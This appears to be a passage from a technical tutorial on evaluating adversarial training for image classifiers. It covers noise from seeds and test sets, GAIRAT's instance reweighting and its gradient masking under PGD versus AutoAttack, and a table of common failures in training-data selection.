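Training five networks on each side of the comparison reduces both kinds of noise. The seed noise falls to $0.35/\sqrt5\approx0.16$ points. If two runs on the same selection disagree on 700 images, then about 700 of the 800 disagreements come from the seeds and partly average out. The test-set noise is then $\sqrt{100+700/5}\approx15$ images, or 0.15 points.

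| | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set noise | 0.28 points | 0.15 points |
| Seed noise | 0.35 points | 0.16 points |
| Combined (root of the summed squares) | 0.45 points | 0.22 points |
| Gain of 0.5 points, in standard errors | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Even if the selections were equally good, a gain of at least this size would appear about one time in seven with one run per selection, but it would be fairly convincing with five. The combined figures slightly overstate the noise because both rows include some of the same variation between seeds.

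### A large gain under a weak attack

Repeating runs does not make up for testing with a weak attack, as geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) shows. GAIRAT keeps every training image but gives more weight to those near the decision boundary. Selecting only boundary images is an extreme version of this, because discarded images have zero weight.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the attack steps during which the network still classifies the image correctly. If this count is $\kappa$ out of $K$ steps, the weight before normalisation is

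$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0$, an image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1, one that it classifies correctly for half the attack steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that it classifies correctly through all of them has a weight of about 0.00005.

An appendix to *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* describes the weights as larger for images farther from the boundary. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula in another appendix of the same paper gives larger weights to images near the boundary. The original paper, *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), also describes them that way, as does *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021).

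The reasoning behind GAIRAT is plausible. Fitting images under attack takes a lot of network capacity, and late in training the network already classifies most images correctly under attack. If all images are weighted equally, the many safe ones can outweigh the few vulnerable ones. The original experiments were also careful in most respects, using five seeds and reporting both the best and the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT reached 57.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, versus 52.0% for plain adversarial training, and a PGD attack with five restarts gave a similar result. The difference was about ten times the variation between seeds.

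*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* tested GAIRAT under more attacks, along with MART, a variant of TRADES. MART weights the smoothness penalty by one minus the probability of the correct label, so it also emphasises hard images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.07% | 59.51% | 52.56% | 53.81% |
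| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.04% | 59.33% | 51.75% | 53.39% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% | 48.58% | 46.57% |
| Square Attack | 56.19% | 41.98% | 55.20% | 52.76% |
| PGD examples made against another network | 62.24% | 58.06% | 63.19% | 60.73% |

GAIRAT scores 7.4 points higher than plain training under ten-step PGD but 15.8 points lower under AutoAttack. Using 1,000 PGD steps instead of ten hardly changes its score, so running PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem.

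Square Attack can help detect when PGD overestimates robustness. It uses no gradients, so it should normally be weaker than PGD, as it is against plain adversarial training. Against GAIRAT it is much stronger than PGD, which suggests that the model's gradients are unreliable for PGD. MART shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

Models trained with extra data still need to be tested against strong attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra images, and its robust accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Changing only the loss that the attack maximises during training can also widen the gap between PGD and stronger attacks. With extra data, cross-entropy and a margin loss gave almost the same robust accuracy under 40-step PGD (61.46% and 61.53%), but 58.41% and 55.18% under the stronger attacks.

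### How hard examples mislead PGD

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's logits by 10 while computing the PGD attack, which lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change made the attack weaker against plain adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that reweighting causes a subtle form of gradient masking.

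The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests why scaling helps. If $z_c$ are the logits and $\alpha$ is the factor that multiplies them, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\alpha\sum_{c\ne y}p_c\,\big(\nabla_x z_c-\nabla_x z_y\big),\qquad p_c\propto e^{\alpha z_c}$$

PGD uses only the sign of this gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero. Its direction is a weighted mix of the directions towards each wrong class. If two wrong classes have logits of 1.0 and 0.7, the first gets only 1.35 times the weight of the second at $\alpha=1$, but 20 times the weight at $\alpha=10$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore concentrates the attack on the wrong class with the highest logit. This would help against a network whose logits are close together, and GAIRAT may produce such a network because it puts little weight on images that are already safe.

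Ambiguous images can also make the loss harder to maximise. A blurry ship and a blurry airplane may look so similar that the regions the attacker can reach around them overlap, yet training assigns a different label to each. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* suggests that this pulls attacks that start from similar features towards different classes. In its experiment with these two classes, unstable images from both greatly widened the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, mainly for ships, while unstable images from only one class widened it just slightly.

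The validation attack matters as much as the test attack, because choosing a cut-off by its PGD score could favour the selection for which PGD most overestimates robustness.

### Common failures and their signs

The signs in this table are reasons to investigate, since several failures can look alike.

| Failure | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test images in the pool | Robust accuracy drops after stricter duplicate removal | Remove near-duplicates of test images before scoring |
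| Class imbalance | Some classes improve while others get worse | Compare robust accuracy by class, and select a set number per class |
| Irrelevant images | A hand check finds many images outside the task's classes, especially near the cut-off | Improve the relevance filter or keep fewer images |
| Too little diversity | Many selected images are near-copies, and robust overfitting returns | Add random images or penalise similarity |
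| Underfitting | Robust accuracy is low even on the training images | Train longer or use a larger network |
| Overestimated robustness | The gain shrinks or disappears under AutoAttack, or Square Attack beats PGD | Repeat all comparisons under AutoAttack |

A larger selection can give worse results than a smaller one because it contains irrelevant images or because the network underfits. Training a larger network for longer on both selections helps to distinguish these causes. If the larger selection then gives better results, underfitting was probably the main problem.

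The selected data is especially likely to lack diversity when a score ranks images one at a time, because near-duplicates get similar scores. *LiBaGS* adds a diversity term to avoid selecting near-duplicates, and stops adding images when the estimated benefit of adding more becomes too small. A simpler way to check for near-duplicates is to look at each selected image next to its nearest neighbour in the selection, and to do the same for a random selection of equal size.
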